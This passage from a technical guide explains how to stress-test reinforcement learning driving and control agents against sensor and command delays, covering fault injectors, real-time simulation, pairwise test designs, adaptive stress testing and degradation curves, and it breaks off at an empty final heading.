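RobustRLlib draws a bias at the start of an episode and keeps it until the end. It can also vary the size of a disturbance during the episode, as a ramp, a step or a wave. Many real drifts are much slower than an episode. A pressure gauge that drifts by 1% a week has an effectively constant bias during a one-minute test, so testers can cover the drift with a series of episodes that each use a larger bias. A ramp within the episode is necessary when the software recalibrates its sensors as it runs, because the recalibration may treat a slow enough ramp as a real change.

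When a stress condition combines several faults, the order in which the injector applies them affects what the agent receives. If the injector adds noise before an interpolated delay, the interpolation smooths the noise, whereas noise added after the delay reaches the agent in full. RobustRLlib requires the tester to specify the order.

### When only the total delay matters

If only the total delay matters, as Lee and colleagues hold, a tester can replace separate experiments on sensing, computing and execution delays with a single set. In the standard model the claim is right, and the proof is short. Let readings reach the agent m steps late and commands take effect n steps late. If π is the policy, the command that the agent chooses at step t is

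a(t) = π(y(t − m))

and the command that the actuator carries out at step t is

a(t − n) = π(y(t − n − m))

The two delays appear only as their sum, m + n. How that total is split makes no difference to an agent with a memory either, because it has to remember its last m + n commands to work out the present state.

Under RobustRLlib's rules for the start of an episode, an observation delay of three steps and an action delay of three steps should produce the same run, command for command, if the policy has no memory or randomness. Any difference points to a mistake in one of the buffers. With Gymnasium's zeros at the start, the two runs would generally differ from the first step.

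The proof holds only when all readings are equally late. If a robot turns at 90° a second and its lidar lags 50 ms behind its camera, the two sensors place the same object 4.5° apart. At a distance of 20 m, that is a gap of about 1.6 m, and the robot may treat the object as two. Delaying the robot's commands can't reproduce this error, because both sensors would still place the object in the same position.

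The model also has no timestamps. In the example of the misdated reading, the gap measurement was 200 ms old whether its timestamp was right or wrong, but the software estimated the gap at 40 m in one case and 42 m in the other.

When computing causes the delay, the test loop also can't assume that the agent issues a new command at every step. A policy that computes for 100 ms and can't start the next decision until it has finished issues only ten commands a second, whereas a camera link with a 100 ms delay can still deliver 20 pictures a second. To simulate computing delay, the tester therefore has to lengthen the control period as well as add the delay.

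*Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026) includes two test settings that separate the effect of delay from that of the control period. Both have a control period of 50 ms, but one has no added delay and the other has a delay of 50 ms, so any difference between their results comes from the delay. In the remaining settings, the delay and the period rise together to 100, 150 and 200 ms, which is closer to how a slow policy behaves but makes it impossible to tell which of the two caused the harm.

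Merging delays is therefore reasonable for an agent with one sensor, or several that lag equally, as long as the delay is constant and the command rate stays the same. Otherwise, the tester should inject each delay where it actually occurs.

### Simulators that wait for the agent

The most common mistake in this kind of testing is to let the simulator pause while the agent computes. Most simulators do this, advancing only when the agent returns an action. On a real robot, time continues during every computation, as *Setting up a Reinforcement Learning Task with a Real-World Robot* (2018) points out. In *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Ramstedt and Pal (2019) list pausing the simulator among the tricks researchers use to preserve the standard model, in which nothing changes while the agent chooses. The pause matters little for an agent that writes code, since its surroundings wait for it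 anyway, and *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026) distinguishes this case from real-time tasks. In a driving test, however, the pause lets an agent that takes a second to decide do as well as one that takes a millisecond.

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm*, found that Bench2Drive, a widely used benchmark of 220 short routes in the driving simulator CARLA, pauses the simulation while the model computes. When they changed the simulator to keep running during that time, the driving score of one model, VAD, fell from 42.35 to 31.92, while the score of a lighter model, TCP, hardly changed.

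*SWIFT* (2026) gives a similar comparison for a driving model that takes about 110 ms per decision on this benchmark. The model scored 80.3 under the standard protocol, which counts that time as zero, and 75.6 when its commands took effect 100 ms late. In these tests, each new decision began only when the previous command took effect, so a longer delay also meant fewer decisions. At a delay of 1,000 ms, the picture behind each command would be 2 s old by the time the next command replaced it.

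One remedy is to charge the computing time to the simulated clock. Ji and colleagues time each decision and calculate how many control updates the car should miss:

n = max(0, int(computing time / step length) − 1)

The function int discards the fraction, and the car keeps its previous command for n + 1 steps. With steps of 50 ms and a computing time of 130 ms, n is 1, so the car holds its command for 100 ms and the test ignores the other 30 ms. Any computing time below 100 ms gives n = 0, as if the agent decided instantly. Rounding up to whole steps, three in this example, would overstate the delay slightly, which is the safer error. The measured time also depends on the test computer, here a server with high-end graphics processors. If the release computer is slower, the tester should use the times logged on that computer instead.

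Another remedy is to run the world on its own clock. *Finding the Time to Think* (2026) defines such a loop:

```
at each tick of the clock:
    if the agent has submitted an action, apply it
    otherwise apply a preset fallback action
    advance the world by one frame
```

When the agent is late, the fallback action is often to do nothing. For a car, holding the last command is usually closer to what the actuators would do, and the choice of fallback can determine whether the car crashes.

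Running in real time makes tests harder to repeat. CARLA has an asynchronous mode in which the simulator doesn't wait for the client, but Ji and colleagues avoided it because the server sends frames without a common clock, which can lose data or crash the run. *CARLA2Real* (2024) also warns that this mode doesn't guarantee synchronised data. Advancing the simulator in fixed time steps and taking computing times from a log avoids these problems.

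An agent trained in a simulator that pauses for each action can still perform well in real time. *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo* (2024) trained its agent in a racing game that waited for each action, then ran it in real time, where it beat the best human drivers in 69.3% of laps. An agent that also trained in real time did so in only 7.45%. Pausing can therefore be useful in training, but the safety test has to run in real time.

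The most realistic test short of using a real vehicle is hardware-in-the-loop testing, which runs the agent on the kind of hardware it will use in service while a simulator supplies sensor data in real time. FaultGene uses this set-up and can also flip bits in the processors' registers to see whether the errors affect the driving. The simulator must render each frame on time, because any lateness adds to the delay being tested.

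The tester must also avoid counting a delay twice. If the agent takes 100 ms to compute, a simulator that pauses while the agent computes needs an injected delay of 100 ms to match normal operation. On real hardware this delay already occurs, so injecting another 100 ms would test the agent at 200 ms.

### Checking the injector

The injector can have bugs, which would look like agent faults in the test results. Four checks catch most of these bugs.

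**Zero delay must reproduce the baseline.** The tester runs the same episode without the injector and again with it set to zero delay. In a simulator that waits for the agent, every reading and command should match exactly. A common bug is a buffer that stores a reading before returning the previous one, which adds a step of delay at every setting, including zero. If the runs differ, the tester should first compare two runs without the injector, because some graphics processors don't give identical results each time. On a ROS robot, even an injector that only republishes messages takes time, which the tester has to measure and add to the reported delay.

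**A known pulse tests whether the injector applies the right delay.** The tester replaces the sensor's output with zeros and a single 1 at step 100. With a delay of three steps, the 1 should reach the agent only at step 103. With a delay of two and a half steps, RobustRLlib's interpolation should give 0.5 at steps 102 and 103, while an injector that delivers the newest reading at least as old as the delay should give a 1 at step 103. To test the output side, the tester sends a pulse in the commands and records when it reaches the actuator. Repeating the test with the pulse at the first step exposes mistakes in how the buffer is initialized.

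**The failure detector must read the true state.** The detector is the part of the test software that determines whether an episode has failed. If the injector adds 2 m to the measured gap and the detector uses that measurement, a car that stops 1 m from the lorry counts as having stopped 3 m away. To check for this error, the tester replays a fixed list of commands, so that the agent can't react, and corrupts the sensors as badly as the injector allows. The car moves exactly as it did without the faults, so the detector's result and the recorded distances must stay the same.

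Two runs with the same seed should produce identical logs of delays, dropouts and errors. RobustRLlib gives each fault its own stream of random numbers, so adding sensor noise to a test doesn't change when the delays occur. Drawing the whole fault schedule before the episode starts also helps. If the injector instead draws a number for each message, one extra message from an agent shifts every later fault, so two agents tested with the same seed can face different faults.

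To replay a test from a saved state, the tester also needs the contents of the delay buffers. MuJoCo stores them in the simulation's state for any model that uses delays, but a separate injector has to save its own. On real hardware, reusing the seed reproduces the injected faults but not the computer's timing, so the tester has to log every message and its arrival time to reconstruct a failure.

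## Choosing which stress conditions to test

A fault injector can produce far more stress conditions than anyone has time to run. A single camera freeze can vary in when it starts, how long it lasts, and whether the car is parking or overtaking at the time. The choice of conditions limits what testers can conclude, since an agent's passing every test at 50 ms of delay does not show how it will behave at 200 ms.

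### Three ranges of severity

It helps to sort the candidate conditions by comparing them with those the system has already encountered and with how its parts could behave if they failed. The figures in this table are illustrative.

| Range | Where its limits come from | Example for a car's camera | What a test can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logged | The timing log of the release system | Pictures up to 60 ms late | Whether the agent is safe in ordinary service |
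| Fault | Data sheets, timeouts, restart times, repair records | A 0.5 s freeze while the link reconnects | Whether the agent gets through a particular fault |
| Extreme | The tester, who keeps going until the agent fails | A 5 s freeze | Where and how the agent breaks |

A failure at a delay within the logged range is a defect, because the same delay will occur in normal service even when all the equipment is working. The log also shows how often each delay occurs. If the tester samples delays at those frequencies, in scenarios that resemble real use, the share of failed episodes estimates the failure rate in service.

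A result in the fault range only describes what happens once the fault has occurred. Suppose the car crashes in 10% of episodes with a half-second camera freeze. That means one crash in 10,000 hours of driving if such freezes happen once in 1,000 hours, or one in 1,000 if they happen once in 100. There are usually few records of rare faults, so the tester should report the 10% separately from any guess about how often the camera freezes.

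Tests in the extreme range have no pass mark. They show whether the agent's performance degrades gradually or collapses at once, and whether its fallback takes over in time. They also help catch problems in the test setup. For example, if a car drives normally through a five-second freeze of its only camera, the fault injector probably isn't working.

The largest fault to test often depends on how other components respond to it. Ingenuity's flight computer would start an emergency landing after a tenth of a second without data, so any longer gap would have tested the landing procedure instead of normal flight.

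### The physics of the task sets the scale

Testers can roughly gauge how severe a delay is by comparing it with the time the process needs to use up its safety margin, which is the margin divided by the rate of change. A car with 2 m to spare and a closing speed of 20 m/s uses up that margin in 0.1 s.

An automated insulin system has much longer to react than the car. It adjusts a pump using readings from a sensor under the skin. The sensor measures glucose in the fluid between cells, which lags blood glucose by several minutes, so the readings are late even when the sensor works properly. If a person's blood glucose is 100 mg/dL and falling by 2 mg/dL a minute, a 10-minute-old reading shows 120. At that rate, the person's blood glucose will reach 70, which doctors commonly treat as low, in 15 minutes. An extra second of delay adds only 0.03 mg/dL to the error in the reading, while the car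 travels 20 m in that time.

Delay levels of 0, 50, 100, 200 and 400 ms are therefore sensible for the car. Those delays are too short to make a difference for the pump, which needs steps of 5 or 10 minutes. The pump also needs longer episodes that continue well after the fault ends. Insulin keeps lowering glucose for hours and the pump can't remove a dose it has delivered, so the harm from a stale high reading may appear long after the sensor has recovered.

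The amount of delay that causes failure can also vary within one task. The car that Liu and colleagues tested tolerated less delay at higher speed, but a test that stopped at 400 ms would have produced no crash at either 20 or 35 km/h.

### Sweeps, grids and pairs

Suppose a tester picks six factors (camera delay, network delay, command delay, freeze length, timestamp error and vehicle speed) and five levels of each. A full grid covers every combination, which is 5⁶ = 15,625 conditions. At one minute per episode, running each condition once takes almost 11 days of simulation, and running each 100 times takes about three years.

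A single-factor sweep changes one factor at a time and keeps the other five at their normal level. It needs only 25 runs, one with everything normal and four more for each factor. The cause of a failure is usually obvious, but the sweep can't show whether an agent that copes with a late image or a wrong timestamp alone will fail when both occur together.

A pairwise design includes every combination of levels for every pair of factors, and it also needs only 25 runs. To build one, number the levels from 0 to 4 and let i and j each take all five values. Each of the 25 combinations of i and j gives one run, with the six factors set to

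i, j, i + j, i + 2j, i + 3j, i + 4j

where each sum stands for its remainder after division by 5. With i = 2 and j = 4, for example, the levels are 2, 4, 1, 0, 4 and 3. Because 5 is a prime number, the levels of any two factors are enough to work out i and j, so each pair of levels occurs in exactly one run. No smaller design can work, since two factors with five levels already have 25 combinations.

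Six factors form 15 pairs, which have 375 combinations of levels in total. The pairwise design covers all of them, and the sweep covers 135. But when a pairwise run fails, several factors are usually away from normal, so the tester has to reset them one by one to find out which mattered.

The case for testing combinations rests on studies of past software failures. According to NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, a guide from the US standards agency, one or two conditions were enough to trigger most failures, and failures that needed three or more were progressively rarer. In one NASA database application, a single condition triggered 67% of failures, and combinations of up to two accounted for 93%. NIST nevertheless warns that pairs are not enough and recommends covering all combinations of four to six factors. For six factors at five levels, the smallest designs have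 these sizes:

| Covers every combination of | Runs |
|---|---|
| 2 factors | 25 |
| 3 factors | 125 |
| 4 factors | 625 |
| 5 factors | 3,125 |
| 6 factors | 15,625 |

The 25-run design includes only a fifth of the three-factor combinations, and this gap can matter more with delays than in conventional software because delays add up. Suppose the camera, network and command delays can each be 0, 20, 40, 60 or 80 ms, and the agent crashes when they total more than 230 ms, which happens only when all three are at 80 ms. If these delays take the first three places in the design above, their total never exceeds 220 ms, so none of the 25 runs triggers the crash. Where only the total delay matters, the tester should combine the three into one factor and test it up to 240 ms.

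Severe levels cause a different problem. If the longest freeze always makes the car crash, the five runs that contain it can't be used to assess the other factors, and 50 of the pairs that don't involve the freeze go untested. Extreme levels therefore belong in sweeps. Chance also matters, because a pair that causes a crash one time in ten will usually pass its only run. A later section covers how many episodes each condition needs.

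### Faults that matter at one moment

These designs fix the size of each fault but not its timing, which may decide the outcome. In *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019) describe a car travelling at 33.5 m/s on a motorway. Another car cuts in, and the distance to spare after braking falls from 20 m to 2 m. If a fault raises the throttle command from 0.2 to 0.6 at that point, the first car can no longer avoid a crash. The same fault would probably have done no harm a few seconds earlier.

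Their tool, DriveFI, was an early attempt to find such moments automatically. It calculates a safety potential:

δ = d_safe − d_stop

Here d_safe is how far the car can travel without hitting anything, and d_stop is the distance it needs to stop. A fault is critical if δ is positive without it and zero or negative with it. DriveFI predicts the car's motion after a fault using a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how each part of the driving software affects the others, and then recalculates δ. This avoids having to simulate every fault.

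DriveFI, a tool that selects which faults to inject, was tested on driving software from NVIDIA and Baidu. Each candidate fault forced one output of the software to its minimum or maximum value. Simulating all 98,400 candidates would have taken 615 days. DriveFI selected 561 in less than four hours, and 460 of these proved hazardous in simulation. They clustered in 68 of the 7,200 scenes. Injecting 5,000 faults at random over several weeks produced no hazards.

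That comparison overstates the tool's advantage. If at least 460 of the 98,400 faults are hazardous, 5,000 faults drawn at random from the same list should include about 23 hazardous ones or more. The random experiments probably used milder faults, since they included single-bit errors in the processor. Fewer than 2% of those errors led to wrong commands, and the car recovered every time.

Jha and colleagues explain that the software recalculates its commands 60 to 100 times a second, so a brief error rarely lasts long enough to matter. Recalculating does not correct a persistent delay, because each new calculation also starts from old data.

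### Adaptive stress testing

DriveFI looks for a single fault at a single moment. But several images in a row can arrive late, and the number of possible sequences of delays grows exponentially with the length of the episode. Adaptive stress testing (AST) searches these sequences for the most probable one that makes the agent fail.

Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, use the word disturbance for anything random in the simulation, such as wind, sensor noise or another driver's behaviour. In a delay test, the disturbance at each step could be how late the next picture arrives. If xₜ is the disturbance at step t, sₜ is the state of the simulation and E is the set of failure states, the task is to

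maximise p(x₀ | s₀) · p(x₁ | s₁) · … · p(x_{T−1} | s_{T−1})

subject to s_T being in E

Without the probabilities, the search would too easily find crashes that no agent could avoid, such as when an oncoming car swerves across the road at the last moment.

AST treats the search as a reinforcement learning problem in which a second agent chooses the disturbances and earns a reward when the agent under test fails. The reward at each step is

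- R_E, a constant of zero or more, if the episode ends in failure;
- −d if the episode ends without a failure, where d is the miss distance, a measure of how close it came to one;
- log p(xₜ | sₜ) at every other step.

The logarithms sum over an episode to the logarithm of the product above, so the most probable failure has the highest total. The miss distance guides the search before it has found any failure, because a miss of 3 m scores higher than a miss of 30 m. The gap between R_E and −d must be large enough that an improbable episode ending in failure still scores higher than a probable one without a failure.

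One way to search is Monte Carlo tree search. The algorithm stores the disturbances it has tried as a tree that starts at the beginning of the episode, with a branch for each choice. In each simulated episode it works as follows:

1. At each branching point, it takes the branch with the highest value of Q + c√(ln N / n). Q is the average total reward that followed this branch in earlier episodes, N is the number of visits to the branching point, and n is the number of times the algorithm has taken this branch. The square root favours branches that it has rarely tried, and c sets how strongly.
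2. If a branching point has few branches for its number of visits, the algorithm draws a new random disturbance instead.
3. When it leaves the part of the tree that it has already built, it adds a new branching point and finishes the episode with random disturbances.
4. It updates Q for every branch it used.

The algorithm doesn't need access to the simulator's internals. It chooses only the random seed for each step, and the simulator uses the seed to generate a disturbance and returns the disturbance's probability. Rerunning the simulation with the same seeds reproduces the failure exactly, as long as nothing else in the simulation is random.

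Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues used this method on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They counted a near mid-air collision as a failure, defined as two aircraft passing within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The search controlled the pilots' manoeuvres and ran up to 2,000 simulations for each starting position. It found near mid-air collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and 25 of 100 between three. In a separate comparison on two-aircraft encounters, random sampling with the same computing time found none.

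Delay caused some of these failures. The simulated pilots took five seconds to respond to a first instruction and three seconds to respond to later ones. In several encounters, the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five-second delay. ACAS X had correctly issued a climb instruction to the higher aircraft, but that aircraft was below the other by the time its pilot began to climb, so the instruction was no longer right.

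*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) used a driving test to compare tree search with deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network to choose the disturbances. A car approached a pedestrian crossing at about 11 m/s while each method controlled the pedestrians' movements and the noise in the car's sensors. Both methods found collisions in all three scenarios.

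| Scenario | Simulator steps, one tree search (average) | Simulator steps, deep reinforcement learning | Who was to blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, starting close to the car's lane | 4.9 million | 800,000 | Pedestrian |
| One pedestrian, starting 2 m further back | 18,500 | 800,000 | Car |
| Two pedestrians | 16 million | 1 million | Pedestrian |

Deep reinforcement learning found a more probable collision than tree search in every scenario. Koren and colleagues also say it needs far less computation, but they multiply the tree-search step counts by 100 to allow for repeated searches. Without that factor, tree search needed fewer steps in the second scenario. The two counts also measure different things, because the tree-search count stops at the first collision, while the neural network's count continues until its solution settles.

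### Unavoidable and repeated failures

The engineers found something to fix only in the second scenario, where the car ignored anyone who had not yet stepped into the road, leaving it very little time to react. In the other two, the pedestrian walked into the car's path in a way from which the engineers could not learn how to improve the software.

A known weakness of adaptive stress testing (AST) is that its reward treats all failures alike, so the search often settles on one that the agent couldn't have avoided and then keeps finding small variations of it. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, ran a test with two cars and two pedestrians. In all 25 failures the search returned, a pedestrian approached a car that had already stopped.

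One of the two changes tried to the reward counts a collision only if the car behaved improperly for more than a set share of the episode. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal rules for safe distances and proper reactions, defined improper behaviour. In a test with one pedestrian, the car behaved improperly for more than a quarter of the episode in most of the collisions that the search then found.

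The other change gives a bonus for failures that differ from those already found. It divides the path of each vehicle or pedestrian into n segments and compares the centres c of matching segments:

D = (1/n) · Σ ‖c₁ⁱ − c₂ⁱ‖

The bonus increases with the average distance D. With this bonus, the two-car search again returned 25 failures. In four of them the front car did not brake enough for a pedestrian, and in six the second car came too close to the first. The pedestrian still caused the other 15. The bonus rewards variety regardless of who was at fault, and Corso and colleagues left combining the two changes to future work.

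Delay tests need a similar rule. If the search is allowed to freeze the camera for a whole episode, it will, and the tester will learn nothing from the resulting crash. The tester can limit each disturbance to the fault range and require that the agent pass the same episode without the fault.

### FADE and its physical tests

*Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Tian, Ding and colleagues, 2025) presents FADE, a tool that tests Apollo, Baidu's driving software, which combines camera and lidar data. The team examined how damage or the surroundings could impair the parts of each sensor, and identified 16 camera faults and 8 lidar faults. FADE combines faults only when they have a common cause, such as a strong light that dazzles both sensors.

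For each fault, FADE generates 100 traffic scenarios and first runs them without the fault. In scenarios where the car drives safely, FADE then tries four random settings of the fault, such as different angles for a lidar knocked out of alignment by a bump. A genetic algorithm then searches for more harmful settings. It scores each setting by how much it raises the risk of collision and how far it moves the car from its fault-free path, then combines and alters the four highest-scoring settings to produce the next set. The search stops when the top four stay the same for three rounds.

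A violation can be a collision, a traffic offence, blocking another road user or failing to reach the destination. The team repeated each search ten times, and the table gives the average number of violations for some of the faults.

| Fault | Camera | Lidar |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor turned out of line | 0.6 | 95.0 |
| Sensor moved from its mounting position | 0.6 | 90.6 |
| Broken lens | 34.2 | – |
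| Overexposure | 28.1 | – |
| Mist on the lens | 0.2 | – |
| Lost laser beams | – | 60.8 |
| Noise from faulty circuits | – | 51.0 |

Lidar faults did far more harm than camera faults, even when both sensors had the same fault. Apollo relies on lidar for distances, so if the lidar points the wrong way, Apollo puts every obstacle in the wrong place and can't use the camera to correct the error. Choosing settings at random exposed fewer violations than using the genetic algorithm for the same number of trials.

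The team then tried to recreate some of the simulated failures on a real vehicle that ran Apollo, using cardboard boxes in place of other road users. It covered part of the camera lens with paper, scattered confetti on the lens, turned or moved the lidar, and shone a bright torch at both sensors. The share of simulated failures that happened again ranged, on average, from 60% with the covered lens to 92% with the bright light.

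These rates measure how often a failure found in simulation was real, but not how many real failures the simulation missed, because the team selected only cases that had already failed in simulation, from faults that had caused many violations. FADE's faults don't include delays or frozen data, but the method would extend to them easily, by searching over when a freeze starts and how long it lasts.

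The same kind of comparison can show whether a new version of an agent is worse than the old one. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues ran ACAS X alongside TCAS, the system it was due to replace, and searched for encounters in which only one of them failed. Of the 27,000 flight paths the search returned, 28 ended in a near collision with ACAS X but not with TCAS. When the team swapped the two systems and searched again, it found 39 flight paths that ended in a near collision only with TCAS.

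### Finding the boundary

FADE's average of 95 for a misaligned lidar doesn't measure how much misalignment the car tolerates. FADE searches for the worst setting it can find, so the count depends on the largest angle it is allowed to try. To set a limit, the tester needs to find the boundary between conditions the agent tolerates and conditions it doesn't.

A simple calculation shows roughly where to look. Suppose an obstacle appears at a distance g in front of a car that travels at speed v and brakes at a rate a. The car can stop in time only if the delay τ satisfies

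τ ≤ (g − v²/2a) / v

With g = 40 m and a = 8 m/s², the limit is 1.73 s at 15 m/s, 0.75 s at 20 m/s and 0.17 s at 24 m/s. A grid with the same delays at every speed would place most runs far from this curve, where the result is almost certain in advance. The agent's real limit may be lower, because the formula assumes that the agent brakes fully as soon as it receives the picture.

A tester can find the limit for a single factor by repeated halving. If the car stops in time with a 0.4 s delay and crashes with a 1.2 s delay, the next test is at 0.8 s, and its result shows which half contains the limit. Six tests narrow the interval from 0.8 s to 12.5 ms. An evenly spaced sweep would need 63 tests for the same resolution.

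Halving assumes that every delay below the limit is safe, which may be false. An agent trained only with a 100 ms delay may do worse with no delay, so the tester should also try a few delays well below the limit. Halving also assumes that repeated tests give the same result. Near the boundary, an agent often crashes in some episodes and not in others, so one unlucky episode can make the search continue in the wrong range. The tester then has to define the boundary as the delay at which the failure probability reaches a chosen value, such as 1%, and run many episodes at each delay tested.

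With two or three factors, the tester can fit a statistical model to the results so far and run the next test where the model's pass-or-fail prediction is least certain. This puts most of the tests near the boundary between passing and failing, but the number of tests needed rises quickly with each extra factor.

Boundary search also makes AST's results more useful. Once AST has found a sequence of late pictures that causes a crash, the tester can restore the pictures to their normal timing one at a time, or shorten all the delays together, until the crash disappears. This shows which late pictures caused the crash and how much shorter the delays must be to avoid it.

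### What a search result is worth

The share of a search's runs that end in failure should not be taken as the system's failure rate. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (Moss, Lee and colleagues, 2020) reports that adaptive stress testing (AST) found 4,394 failures in 5,000 runs of software that calculates an aircraft's path, while random sampling found five. AST's 88% mostly reflects that, once it has found a failure, it repeats it in more probable forms. Its lead was much smaller in finding the first failure, which came at run 61 with AST and run 128 with random sampling.

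When AST searched for failures in ACAS X, it found near collisions in 18% of its two-aircraft encounters. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory ran a later version of ACAS X through about six million encounters from a similar traffic model, without searching for failures. The probability of a near collision was about 0.017%, roughly a thousand times lower.

An agent's risk is the total probability of all the sequences that make it fail. A million such sequences, each with a probability of one in a billion, add up to a risk of one in a thousand. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) suggests that AST still bounds risk because no other failure is more likely than the most likely one, but this limits only the probability of each single sequence. Even that limit requires the search to have found the most likely failure, and the paper warns that AST can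 settle on a failure that is only the most likely among similar ones.

Which failure is most likely also depends on the assumed probabilities. AST in its original form makes the usual assumption that disturbances are independent from one step to the next, which is a bad one for late data because late pictures tend to come in bursts. Suppose an agent can fail within ten pictures either when two separate pictures are late or when three in a row are. In the left-hand column below, every picture has a 2% chance of being late. In the right-hand column, the chance is 2% if the previous picture was on time and 50% if it was late. The figures are for one particular sequence of each kind, with the last picture on time.

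| What makes the agent fail | Independent delays | Delays in bursts |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate late pictures | 1 in 2,900 | 1 in 11,000 |
| Three late pictures in a row | 1 in 140,000 | 1 in 450 |

AST would report the two separate pictures as the most likely failure if delays were independent, but the three in a row if delays came in bursts, which make that sequence about 300 times more probable. The tester can include bursts by making the link's condition part of the simulator's state and taking the probabilities from the timing log, though there may be no such log for rare faults.

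Sometimes nobody can write down the probabilities. Du and Driggs-Campbell (2023), in *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts*, give the example of traffic in which drivers make discrete choices, such as changing lanes, and react to one another. They instead train a classifier on situations that people have labelled safe or dangerous, and reward the search for reaching dangerous situations rather than probable ones. In one of their two highway tests, the car spent a median of 32% of the time before a failure in unsafe situations, compared with 21% when the search was guided by the distance to the car in front. Because the search does not try to find the most likely failure, its results do not measure how often the agent will fail.

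Searches are therefore best for finding defects, while estimates of risk need conditions that the tester chose or drew at random in advance. An engineer who wants to fix an agent before release will learn more from one reproducible crash than from thousands of uneventful episodes. But if the team retrains the agent on the crashes a search found, passing tests under those same conditions proves little, and the team should run a new search.

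A search that finds no failures is hard to interpret because, as Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues acknowledge, there may be no reachable failure, or the algorithm may have missed it. Testers can check the search by planting a defect in the agent, such as making it ignore every image that arrives within a second of a lane change. If the search can't find that defect within its budget, finding no others is weak evidence that there are none.

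## How safety falls as delay grows

A degradation curve plots a safety measure against the size of a stress condition, such as delay. It shows whether the risk beyond a limit rises slowly or all at once, and whether any measurement gave a warning beforehand. A boundary search returns only the limit, such as the delay at which a car crashes in 1% of episodes.

Su and colleagues used a standard reinforcement learning algorithm to train an agent to drive on a simulated highway, where the simulation paused until the agent chose each action. They then added a delay between observation and action, during which traffic kept moving, and raised it in steps of 0.05 s up to 0.50 s. They ran one series of tests with the same delay for every decision and another with delays that varied randomly around the same average.

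The researchers recorded how often the car was out of its lane, its headway (the time gap to the vehicle in front) and its time to collision (how long it would take to hit that vehicle if both kept their current speeds). The table gives the 10th percentile of time to collision, so a tenth of the readings were shorter than the value shown.

| Delay, fixed or average (s) | Out of lane, fixed delay | Out of lane, random delay | Time to collision, fixed (s) | Time to collision, random (s) | Median headway, fixed (s) |
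|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 28.0 | 28.0 | 4.8 |
| 0.10 | 0.01% | 0.63% | 25.0 | 17.6 | 4.1 |
| 0.15 | 3.3% | 3.5% | 20.7 | 15.4 | 4.2 |
| 0.20 | 23% | 12% | 16.9 | 14.5 | 4.6 |
| 0.25 | 24% | 19% | 16.5 | 13.4 | 4.7 |
| 0.30 | 54% | 28% | 11.7 | 12.7 | 4.7 |

In the formal model the team built from such data, the agent is out of lane in 0.63% of decision steps, not of journeys. It decides about once a second, so this is roughly 23 seconds out of lane per hour of driving.

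### A threshold in the curve

With a fixed delay of up to 0.10 s, the car kept to its lane almost perfectly. It was out of its lane in 3.3% of steps at 0.15 s, 23% at 0.20 s and 54% at 0.30 s, and the figure levelled off at about 63% from 0.40 s. A tester who stopped at 0.10 s and extrapolated from those results would have wrongly predicted that the car would be safe at 0.20 s.

The hovering drone's feedback loop had a similar threshold at its stability limit. Su and colleagues didn't establish that the same mechanism caused the threshold in their agent, but the curve's shape is enough reason to space the tests closely where it starts to rise. In their case, nearly all the useful information lies at delays between 0.10 and 0.20 s.

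The horizontal axis shows only the delay that the team added. The agent decides about once a second, so even without added delay, each command is based on an observation that is about a second old by the time the next command replaces it. The threshold between 0.10 and 0.15 s is in addition to that age, and an agent that decided ten times a second could have a different threshold.

Time to collision worsened at a shorter delay than the lane figure did. At a fixed delay of 0.10 s, it had fallen from 28.0 to 25.0 s, while lane keeping looked unaffected. A measure of margin can shrink gradually as the agent approaches failure, whereas a yes-or-no measure stays at zero until failures begin. Testers should plot at least one measure of each kind.

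### Jitter does harm before the average looks bad

Random delays averaging 0.10 s put the car out of its lane about 60 times as often as a fixed delay of 0.10 s. The time to collision was affected at even shorter delays. It fell to 18.9 s, a third below its normal value, with random delays averaging 0.05 s, but was 27.8 s with a fixed delay of 0.05 s.

This is because an average delay of 0.10 s includes many longer delays. If the delays follow an exponential distribution, which Su and colleagues use in another part of their analysis, the share of decisions with a delay above d is e^(−d/m), where m is the average. For m = 0.10 s, 22% of decisions would have a delay of more than 0.15 s and 5% more than 0.30 s, so the car would regularly have delays in the range where safety falls steeply.

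At longer average delays the effect reverses, and random delay is less harmful than fixed delay. With an average delay of 0.30 s, the car was out of its lane in 28% of steps when the delay was random and 54% when it was fixed. Fixed delay makes every decision 0.30 s late, while random delay still leaves 28% of decisions less than 0.10 s late. Jitter is therefore most harmful at small average delays, where an operating limit is likely to be set.

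Averaging the fixed-delay curve over the expected delays cannot reliably replace the random tests. With the same exponential distribution and an average delay of 0.10 s, this calculation predicts that the car will be out of its lane in about 7% of steps, over ten times the measured 0.63%. At an average of 0.30 s, it predicts 29%, almost exactly what the team measured. A likely explanation for the overestimate is that when delays are short on average, a timely decision usually follows a late one and corrects the mistake. If so, bursts of late decisions would do more harm than these results show.

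### Measures that hide the failure

Median headway fell from 4.8 s to 4.1 s at a fixed delay of 0.10 s, then rose to 5.0 s at a delay of 0.50 s. At that longest delay, the car was out of its lane in 63% of steps, so median headway alone is a poor measure of safety. Headway may have risen because a car that has left its lane often has nothing in front of it. The median also describes typical moments, so it can miss the unusual ones in which collisions happen.

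A curve can also look flat because the agent drives badly even without delay. Su and colleagues point out that further deterioration may not show in such an agent, so the tester should check the zero-delay result before interpreting the rest of the curve. They also warn that other measures or percentiles could have given different results. They tested only one agent, which they trained with no delay in order to study a switch to a backup controller, and other agents may have different thresholds.

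### What robust training methods add

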